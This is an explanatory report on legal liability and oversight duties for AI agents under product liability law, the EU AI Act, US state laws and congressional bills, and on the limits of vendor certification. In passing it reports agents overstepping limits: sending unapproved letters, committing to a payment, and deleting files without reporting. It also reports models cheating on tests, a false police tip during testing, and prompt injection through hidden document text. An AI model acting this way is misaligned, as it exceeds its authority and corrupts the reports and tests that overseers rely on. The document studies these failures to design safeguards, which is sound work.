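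In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product, because it was neither tangible property nor sufficiently like it, and because information and recommendations are not products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. A federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

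The *Garcia* distinction is useful for agents. Bad legal advice in the engagement letter looks like expression, but sending the letter without approval is an act of the software that the provider could have prevented by design. But the decision came early in one case and does not bind other courts. American product liability also usually excludes purely financial loss, so even a clear ruling that agents are products would not help the visitor who missed her deadline.

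### The White House prefers lawsuits

These limits matter more because the Trump administration wants to rely on lawsuits to keep AI safe. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

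On October 9, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and fix any harm. Anthropic had recently revealed that its models gave the police a false tip during a test.

Legal experts doubt that current law can do what Bessent expects. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the model developer or the business using the agent should be held responsible. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps in current law, especially for model developers.

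Weil's warning is strongest for acts that the law punishes only when someone intended them. If an agent physically injures someone, the victim may well have a claim in negligence or product liability without proving intent. If the harm is only financial, the claim is much weaker. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for not reasonably restricting their models' ability to hack, and Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

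### Does one bad act prove a defect?

The recitals give a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an example of an obvious malfunction. American courts can likewise infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, if it didn't result solely from other causes. An agent that sends a letter without approval while its approval setting is on resembles the bottle, since the setting exists to prevent that.

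It is harder to draw a conclusion when an agent with permission to send letters sends one to the wrong person. The cause could be the provider's design, the firm's instructions, hidden text in an uploaded document, or the kind of mistake even a good agent occasionally makes. The same software may handle an identical enquiry correctly the next day.

Testing doesn't fully resolve this. Suppose an agent sends an unapproved letter in one enquiry out of 1,000 on average, and that the enquiries are independent. A provider that tested the agent on 1,000 enquiries would have about a 37% chance of seeing no such letter. A clean test therefore doesn't show that the agent is safe, and it is hard to estimate from a single bad letter how often the agent fails.

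The outcome may depend on what the court compares the agent with. The provider would compare it with a human receptionist, who might send the wrong letter more often, while the visitor would compare it with the same agent plus an approval step. Her comparison is closer to the American test for design defects. It also makes the exact failure rate less important, because she does not need to prove that mistakes are common if they are foreseeable and a cheap safeguard would stop them.

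A finding that one customer's agent is defective could also affect other customers. The recitals to the European directive allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Two firms' agents might belong to the same series if they run the same version, although the provider could reply that their instructions and permissions differ. A later fix isn't enough to prove a defect, because the directive doesn't allow courts to treat a product as defective solely because a better version exists.

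### The "Reasonable Agent" proposal

Yao offers a way to judge an agent's design without working out why its model behaved as it did. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, an agent would have to describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant sums or have legal consequences. A system without these confirmation steps could be defective in design.

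Yao's main example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had authorised outreach but not a payment of that size. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A spending cap or a confirmation step would have stopped the agent from making the commitment overnight.

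Under the standard, agents should also show how certain they are and where their information comes from, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some technical steps, such as running commands. Yao would add similar approval steps where the legal consequences are serious, for instance before an agent publishes a factual claim about someone.

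Users could waive some checks. A user who made an informed and specific choice to let an agent act alone would bear a larger share of the blame if something went wrong. But permission to "send replies autonomously", for example, would not extend to inventing defamatory claims.

The proposal's practical advantage is that a judge can see whether a confirmation step exists, but its existence does not show that it works. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking, that displays of uncertainty may overload them, and that repeated checks may encourage workarounds. Nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or how people ordinarily rely on agents.

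The category of high-risk actions is also very broad, since every email to a client affects a third party. A provider could protect itself by requiring approval for all of them, leaving a lawyer to click "confirm" 200 times a day and take the blame for any bad email. The confirmation step would then treat a flaw in the provider's design as a failure of the lawyer's supervision. Yao asks for proportionate checks and allows narrower tools such as spending caps, which helps, but courts would still have to decide which emails need approval.

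Another objection is that Heyneman's loss was purely financial, so neither the EU directive nor the usual American rules on defective products would compensate it. Yao also relies on the law of independent contractors, treating a user who sets only the goal like a client who leaves the method to a contractor. That comparison fits Heyneman better than it fits a law firm that writes the agent's instructions and sets its permissions.

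The logs are a weak point too, because the company most likely to face a claim often controls them. Yao proposes that courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, which would give the company a reason to keep complete records.

### Two deletions by the same agent

Suppose a German law firm puts a newly released intake agent on its website in January 2027. A visitor gives the agent access to an online folder containing papers about her dispute and 4,000 family photographs. The agent is supposed to copy the papers but deletes the photographs, and she pays a specialist €3,000 to recover them. The directive covers this loss, unlike a missed deadline, because the photographs are private data.

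In one version, the firm gave the agent permission only to read files, but a fault in the provider's software let it do more. The provider is liable as the manufacturer. The visitor can argue that this was an obvious malfunction and ask for the provider's records. The excellent references the firm had for the provider don't affect her claim against the provider. If she also sued the firm for negligence, it would have a good defence, because it chose the provider carefully and set the permission correctly.

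In the other version, the software works as described. By default it can only read files, but the firm gave it full control of visitors' folders so that it could remove duplicates. The agent judged the photographs irrelevant and deleted them. The firm is the obvious defendant, since intake did not require full control and a careful firm would not have granted it. The firm has probably not become a manufacturer, because it used a setting that the provider offered.

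The provider could still be liable for the second deletion. It could foresee that busy firms would grant more access than they need, and it could have made the agent ask before deleting anything or keep deleted files for 30 days. If a court found the design defective because it lacked such a safeguard, the provider would owe the visitor the full €3,000 despite the firm's carelessness, but could try to recover part of it from the firm under national law. In many American states, a jury could instead divide responsibility between the provider and the firm, and in some of them the visitor could collect only the provider's share from the provider.

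Yao's standard would make the second claim against the provider easier, because the deletion was irreversible and the agent never asked for confirmation. The provider would have a much stronger defense if its product had asked for confirmation by default and the firm had disabled that step after a clear warning.

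## Provider and deployer duties in AI statutes and bills

Statutes written for AI mostly set out what companies must do before any harm occurs, while product liability law determines who pays after an agent causes harm. The most detailed of these statutes is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It splits most duties between "providers" and "deployers". A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name, so many model developers are providers. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes don't count as deployers.

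The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. An agent's provider and deployer have the most duties if the agent counts as "high-risk".

### Which agents are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its provider intends it for certain uses in eight listed areas. These include education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Finding clients for a law firm is not a listed use, so the intake agent is probably not high-risk. Recruitment, however, is on the list. Suppose a Dutch supermarket chain buys an AI agent that reads job applications, emails rejections to the weakest candidates and invites the others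 to interviews.

The chain's agent stays in the high-risk category even if a manager confirms each rejection. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers may not know what customers will do with them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026 under which the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and foreseeable.

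If the exclusion is effective and the supermarket chain uses the agent to sift applications anyway, the chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must normally help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The chain would then have the heaviest duties in the Act and no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them. Article 25 therefore gives customers a reason to choose a provider carefully, although it doesn't require them to.

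### What the provider checks

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under the original wording of Article 43, parts of which the EU amended in 2026, providers carry out this assessment themselves for recruitment systems and in every other listed area except biometrics, where they sometimes have to involve an independent body.

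The provider then puts the CE marking on the product to indicate that it conforms. For the supermarket chain's agent, the marking would reflect the provider's own conclusion, so a buyer would be wrong to treat it as independent certification.

The assessment may also provide little information about how an agent behaves. Gardhouse and her co-authors argue that accuracy, one of the required qualities, depends on a clear standard for correct output. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so no single decision is clearly right. Recruitment has the same problem, since two sensible managers can draw up different shortlists from the same applications.

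A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new model version that made the agent reject more applicants could qualify. If the first assessment had planned for that update, the provider might not have to repeat it.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers and, where relevant, data on how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must therefore monitor the agent's conduct, but only for the product as a whole. If forty customers reported that the agent was rejecting people with gaps in their careers, the provider could see a pattern that no single customer would notice. It would not have to review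 any particular applicant's rejection.

### Article 14: building an agent that people can oversee

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The people who oversee the system must be able to:

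- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Recital 73 adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. Such a limit might prevent the recruitment agent from sending more than 50 rejections a day without a manager's approval.

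*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for ineffective oversight, points out that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but not to be present. The Act therefore doesn't forbid an agent that rejects applicants overnight, although its provider would have to explain how anyone could effectively oversee it during those hours. But for some systems that identify people from biometric data, two qualified people must normally each verify an identification before the deployer acts on it.

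Gardhouse and her co-authors doubt that providers can meet these requirements for agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, and a rejected applicant may have accepted another job by the time the chain reverses its decision. The provider also needs to know more about the underlying model than the Act obliges its developer to disclose.

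These are good reasons to doubt that a stop button is sufficient, but weaker reasons to doubt Article 14 as a whole, because a provider can also restrict what the agent may do. For example, a provider could let an agent draft rejections but not send them, so the agent would not need a way to retrieve them.

### Article 26: what the deployer does

Article 26 sets out the deployer's side. The supermarket chain would have to:

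- take appropriate measures to use the agent according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions, and pass relevant information to the provider;
- suspend the agent, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
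- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers' representatives, affected workers and applicants that it is using the system.

A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so the duty to report could cover unlawful discrimination against applicants as well as physical harm.

Almost everything on this list concerns conduct. Article 26 does not require a private company to investigate a provider's finances, references or safety record before buying. A public authority has a small duty of selection, because it must not use a high-risk system that it finds has not been registered in the EU database as required. The Act otherwise leaves paperwork checks to importers and distributors, who must verify the CE marking and accompanying documents before passing a system on.

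Article 27 adds a duty to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems, so it would not cover the supermarket chain. Gardhouse and her co-authors also object that one-off or periodic assessments suit agents poorly, because an agent's behaviour can change after it is assessed.

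A financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Those rules focus on the supplier relationship, so a bank could have less explicit instructions for monitoring an agent than a non-financial business such as a supermarket.

The duty to keep logs also has a gap when the recruitment agent runs on the provider's servers, since the provider may then control the logs and have to keep them. The instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret logs, but Article 26 does not itself give the chain a right to copies.

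*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging requirement and still fail to support oversight if people can't learn what they need to know from it. The chain's log, for example, might list every rejection without showing which criteria the agent applied or whether it had permission to decide alone.

### Must the deployer carry out the provider's oversight measures?

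Gardhouse and her co-authors make a more serious criticism of Article 26. A provider must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but on their reading the deployer doesn't have to take them. The general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and the duty to monitor requires only "passive observation" and suspension when a risk appears. The deployer would then have the lightest oversight duties, even though it is the company closest to what the agent does.

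They are right that no sentence in Article 26 plainly orders deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. But the Act's wording, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the recent changes, supports a stronger duty when one reads several articles together:

1. Under Article 14(3), oversight measures may include ones that the provider identifies as appropriate for the deployer to implement.
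2. Under Article 13(3), the instructions for use must contain the human oversight measures referred to in Article 14.
3. Under Article 26(1), the deployer must take appropriate measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with those instructions.
4. The deployer must therefore take appropriate steps to carry out the oversight measures in the instructions.

Article 26(3) also fits this reading. It protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". Protecting freedom over how to implement the measures would make little sense if deployers could ignore them. The requirement to give overseers authority also supports this reading, since overseers would not need authority if they only had to watch. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of planning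 oversight before an agent acts, concludes that organising such oversight could be a deployer's obligation under Article 26.

The stronger duty is the better reading of the text, though a deployer could reply that "use in accordance with the instructions" means operating the product correctly, and that "appropriate" allows it to skip a burdensome measure. No court has ruled on this, and none is likely to soon because Article 26 does not yet apply.

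This reading makes the deployer's duty depend heavily on what the provider writes. If the instructions require a manager to approve every rejection, the supermarket chain would break the law by letting the agent send rejections without that approval. If they only advise the chain to "review outputs regularly", it could comply while reading very little. A provider has a reason to ask for little oversight if it wants an easy sale, but may demand more than any customer will perform if it fears lawsuits. Gardhouse and her co-authors note that American software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who lacked practical control.

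The instructions are therefore worth reading before buying, because they determine much of the supervision the buyer must provide afterwards. Some buyers don't realise they must provide any. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser to such firms before the EU postponed the rules, describes deployers who regard these duties as "the vendor's job".

### What applies now

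Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026, at least for the listed areas. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the law took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

| Rules | Main addressees | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation; AI literacy of staff | Providers and deployers | February 2025 |
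| Rules for general-purpose models | Model developers | August 2025, with two more years for older models |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Providers; deployers for some uses | August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for listed areas, such as recruitment | Providers and deployers | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for regulated products, such as lifts | Providers and deployers | August 2, 2028 |

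Conformity assessment (Article 43) and post-market monitoring (Article 72) are in practice postponed as well. Neither article is in the postponed part of the Act, but both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in that part.

As of December 2026, the supermarket chain has no duty under Article 26 to oversee its recruitment agent, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. If the law firm with the intake agent were in the EU, the agent would already have to tell visitors they were dealing with AI. The disclosure would help a visitor judge what she was reading, but it would not stop the agent from sending her an engagement letter.

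Some agents may remain outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. The rules will cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment agent sold in 2026 could therefore stay outside the rules until it is significantly redesigned, and the Act does not specify whether a new model version counts as a significant change.

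*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that if anything determines whether a human can actually intervene before late 2027, it will be contracts. The new product liability rules give companies another reason to care about human intervention, but don't require anyone to supervise. A buyer who wants an approval step or readable logs this year has to negotiate for them.

Model developers now have duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how those with the most capable general-purpose models can comply. Under the code, they should test a model as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps, consider the risk of losing control of it, and hold it back if the risk is unacceptable. Gardhouse and her co-authors find little in the code about emergency stops or other specific means of controlling agents. These rules might keep a dangerous model off the market and so improve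 the choices of everyone further along the supply chain, but they don't require anyone to check what the supermarket's agent has done.

### Colorado's retreat from a duty of care

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that resembled the EU's approach. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have owed reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a risk management programme, impact assessments, and a yearly review of each system for discrimination. A duty of reasonable care can cover both the choice of a system and its conduct. An employer could have broken it by buying a screening tool with a record of bias, or by ignoring signs of bias in a tool with a good record.

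Colorado's original AI law never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that it was due to start on June 30, 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April while a legal challenge continued. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 189.

The new law drops the duty of care and the risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the result as a system of notices about the use of automated decision-making technology and limited consumer rights after adverse outcomes. From January 1, 2027, developers must also give deployers information about the technology. An employer in Denver will have to tell applicants about its screening agent, but this law will not require the employer to choose the agent carefully or check its rejections for bias.

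Senate Bill 26-189 covers technology that "materially" influences decisions in seven areas: education, employment, residential property, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. The 2024 act also included legal services. Even if the new law did too, it would fit an unauthorised engagement letter poorly, because it addresses decisions that affect people's access to important things, not agents that exceed their instructions.

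SB 189 voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving the technology, and Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. An employer that used the agent in a discriminatory way could not use such a clause to make the vendor pay for it, nor could the vendor shift the cost of its own discrimination to the employer. This gives both companies a reason to check the agent, though SB 189 does not require either to do so.

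### California bars one excuse

California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since January 1, 2026, bars people who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from asserting as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It covers every kind of AI, not just high-risk systems.

The bill does not impose liability without fault. Defendants may still present any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. They may also point to the fault of others, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The injured person must still prove the ordinary elements of a claim. In its analysis of the bill, the California Legislature explained that developers or users are liable for negligence if their oversight or deployment of a system falls below a reasonable standard.

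Suppose the law firm with the intake agent is in California. If the visitor sues, the firm can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided on its own to send the letter. It can argue that the provider's faulty software failed to apply the approval setting, or that nobody could have foreseen the letter. The second argument comes close to the forbidden excuse, but the firm would have to support it with evidence. A firm that gave its agent the goal of winning clients and permission to send email would struggle to show that an unrequested letter was unforeseeable.

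AB 316 therefore supports claims about careless choice and careless supervision equally, without creating a duty of either kind.

UK regulators took a similar position in October 2026, saying in a joint statement that an agent's autonomy does not reduce its deployer's responsibility. They did not specify how much checking is enough. In practice, their position favours attaching oversight duties to the agent's conduct, because a deployer that remains responsible for everything its agent does can't rely on the provider's reputation.

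### Three proposals in Congress

The proposals before the US Congress concentrate on model developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them as they stood in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

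Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The government would vet each model once on behalf of all buyers, as a medicines regulator decides which drugs doctors may prescribe. A law firm could then choose only among products whose models had been approved, but it would still decide whether its agent could send letters. Approval would help with later changes to a model only if new versions needed approval too.

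Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also subject models to evaluation, but would set no binding federal safety standards. Buyers might learn more about the models behind their agents from these evaluations. As in the MONITOR Act, the evaluations would not cover the instructions and permissions that a deployer adds.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to covering both the choice of provider and the agent's conduct. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine models more continuously than a single pre-release test allows. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an intake agent sent a letter nobody asked for, the visitor might have a claim against the model developer, even though the developer probably doesn't know of the law firm.

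That liability would give the developer a strong reason to train models that stay within their instructions. But courts would have to decide what counts as unintended when the firm asked for more clients and the agent sent letters to get them. They would also have to decide how far the developer should be liable for permissions the firm granted. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it.

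Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using existing law. As CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the commission confirmed in October that it was investigating the two companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, which cover both how the models behaved and how the companies responded. The FTC can also use this power against deployers, as it did when it faulted Rite Aid for how the company chose and oversaw its facial recognition systems. A company that uses an AI agent can therefore face an FTC case over careless selection or supervision even if Congress passes none of the three proposals.

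## What vetting a supplier reveals about its agents

A duty to choose a provider carefully is only as useful as what a careful buyer can find out. Suppose the law firm asks the provider of its intake agent for evidence before signing. The provider sends a completed questionnaire, a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, test results for the underlying model and an AIUC-1 certificate. Only the last two involve testing an AI system, and the system tested may not be the one the firm is buying.

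### What each document attests

A questionnaire records what the provider's staff answered on a particular day. Usually nobody outside the provider has checked the answers, though a false one may help the buying firm if it later sues. Specific questions get more useful answers. Almost any provider will answer yes to "Do you maintain appropriate human oversight?", but if the firm asks how many days' notice it will get before the model changes, it can write the answer into the contract.

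For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider chooses whether to add other topics, such as confidentiality. The optional topic closest to an agent's conduct is "processing integrity", or whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation.

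The provider also writes the system description that the accountant examines, and it may leave out its own suppliers' controls. A report on the intake provider could therefore exclude the model developer's controls.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, a company has to show an auditor that it sets AI policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate covers this management system, not an agent's behaviour. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and the auditor doesn't have to test the intake agent. A provider could in principle identify the risk of unapproved letters, document its decision to accept that risk, and keep its certificate.

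A model's published test results are evidence of how it behaves, but they were obtained with the tester's tasks, instructions and tools. The intake provider and the law firm both add their own instructions and tools.

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the firm wants to know, because it is a standard for AI agents. According to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, assessors first define which agent, tools and data flows they will examine. They collect legal, operational and technical documents, and test the agent for made-up statements, unsafe tool use and vulnerability to attacks. After a final audit, the company gets a certificate, a full report and a badge to show buyers. Cursor, a coding assistant, earned its certificate after its agents went through thousands of technical evaluations.

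As part of the scheme, the certification body BSI still audits the applicant organisation's governance, policies, processes and controls, as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains. The certificate's scope also needs checking, because a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the intake provider's certificate might therefore cover a different product. Even if the certificate covers the right agent and the current model version, the assessors can't have tested permissions that the law firm grants after buying the agent.

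### What a deployer can learn only by vetting

Vetting nevertheless reveals things the firm could not learn by watching its agent. The agent may answer every visitor perfectly while the provider stores their messages without encryption, lets all its engineers read them, or uses them to train another model. A SOC 2 report that covers confidentiality is good evidence about storage and access, and the provider's data terms should settle whether it may train on the messages.

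How the developer trained the model also matters. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A buyer can ask how a developer looks for cheating during training and what it does when it finds it. The answer could reveal a risk that has not yet affected the buyer's work. A small law firm is unlikely to get a detailed answer from a model developer, but the intake provider may have more influence.

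The firm can also ask about the provider's update policy. If it only read the agent's letters, it would not notice a new model version until the letters changed, and perhaps not even then.

Even the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has some value. A provider with a working procedure for investigating incidents is more likely to fix the approval bug after the first complaint, which would spare its other customers the same problem.

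### How many failures a certificate prevents

The numbers in this example are invented. One provider in five is poor. Agents from poor providers fail in 2% of tasks, and those from good providers in 0.2%. A certifier passes 95% of good providers and 40% of poor ones.

Out of 1,000 providers, 800 are good and 200 are poor. The certifier passes 760 of the good ones and 80 of the poor ones, so poor providers make up 80 of the 840 certified, or about 9.5%. If every provider's agents handle the same number of tasks, the overall failure rate among certified providers is

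(0.095 × 2%) + (0.905 × 0.2%) ≈ 0.37%,

compared with 0.56% among all providers.

| | All providers | Certified providers | Good providers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of providers that are poor | 20% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 56 | 37 | 20 |
| Failures from good providers' agents | 16 | 18 | 20 |

The certificate prevents about a third of failures, which makes the audit worthwhile when thousands of buyers can share it. But nearly half of the remaining failures come from good providers, and a stricter certifier could not prevent those. Even if buyers could identify and avoid every poor provider, the agents they used would still fail 20 times in every 10,000 tasks.

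Failure rates also differ widely between buyers, which the averages don't show. Almost one in ten certified providers is poor, and agents from a poor provider fail ten times as often as agents from a good one, even though customers of both have the same certificate on file.

The drop in failures depends heavily on how many poor providers pass. If the certifier passed 80% of them instead of 40%, failures would fall only to about 51 per 10,000 tasks. There is little public evidence on how many poor providers get AI certificates, but an experiment in India measured how often pollution auditors passed factories that should have failed.

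### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an annual environmental audit. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. The rules looked strict because the state regulator certified the auditors, renewed their certification every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their two-year experiment included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They picked about half at random and changed the audits there in four ways:

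- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

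To see how the old system was working, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the other factories. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of factories as compliant and put 73% in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found 59% above the limit. These factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

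The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from using more honest auditors. The factories also began to pollute less, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, they couldn't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat visits. They had some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. False reporting continued, but at a lower level.

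A second engineer can check a pollution reading more easily than a second assessor can check an AI agent's judgement, but AI providers often choose and pay their certifiers too. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard helps applicants find and close gaps before the audit. arc42's *AIUC-1* points out that a single small company runs the scheme commercially. This help gives the scheme a commercial interest in its applicants' success, though it may well make agents safer, and nothing here shows that AIUC-1 passes bad ones.

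The Gujarat experiment suggests some remedies. Buyers, insurers or a regulator could pay into a fund that assigns the assessors. An independent laboratory could then repeat a random fifth of their tests on the product customers use, without warning the provider. European banks' pooled audits are a step in this direction, because the customers choose the auditor.

### When a certified company fails

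Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed the company to put the CE marking on its implants. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight inspections of PIP's premises, all of them announced. It never examined PIP's business records, which might have revealed the silicone purchases, or had the implants inspected. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

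In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certification bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent, while the company maintained that the manufacturer, PIP, had deceived it. EU rules now require unannounced audits of medical device makers at least once every five years.

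PIP's auditors examined its quality system and missed the fraud, which was in the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could miss a similar problem if a provider presented a careful procedure for releasing new models and then skipped it when a deadline was close.

Certifiers sometimes skip the checks. TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, told the public that it reviewed certified companies every year. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled the case.

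An AI model can also distort its own test results by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 hacking exercises and audited every run. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The cheating included searching the internet for published solutions and reading answers from files in the testing system. It inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. These were test scores, not certificates, but a buyer who relied on the pass rates would have been misled in much the same way.

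### One company, very different models

Some tests measure cheating directly. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that covers how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

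These are some of the results:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's models span most of the range between the best and worst results. A law firm that approved Google as a developer could end up with a model that cheated in about 8% of runs or one that cheated in more than 60%.

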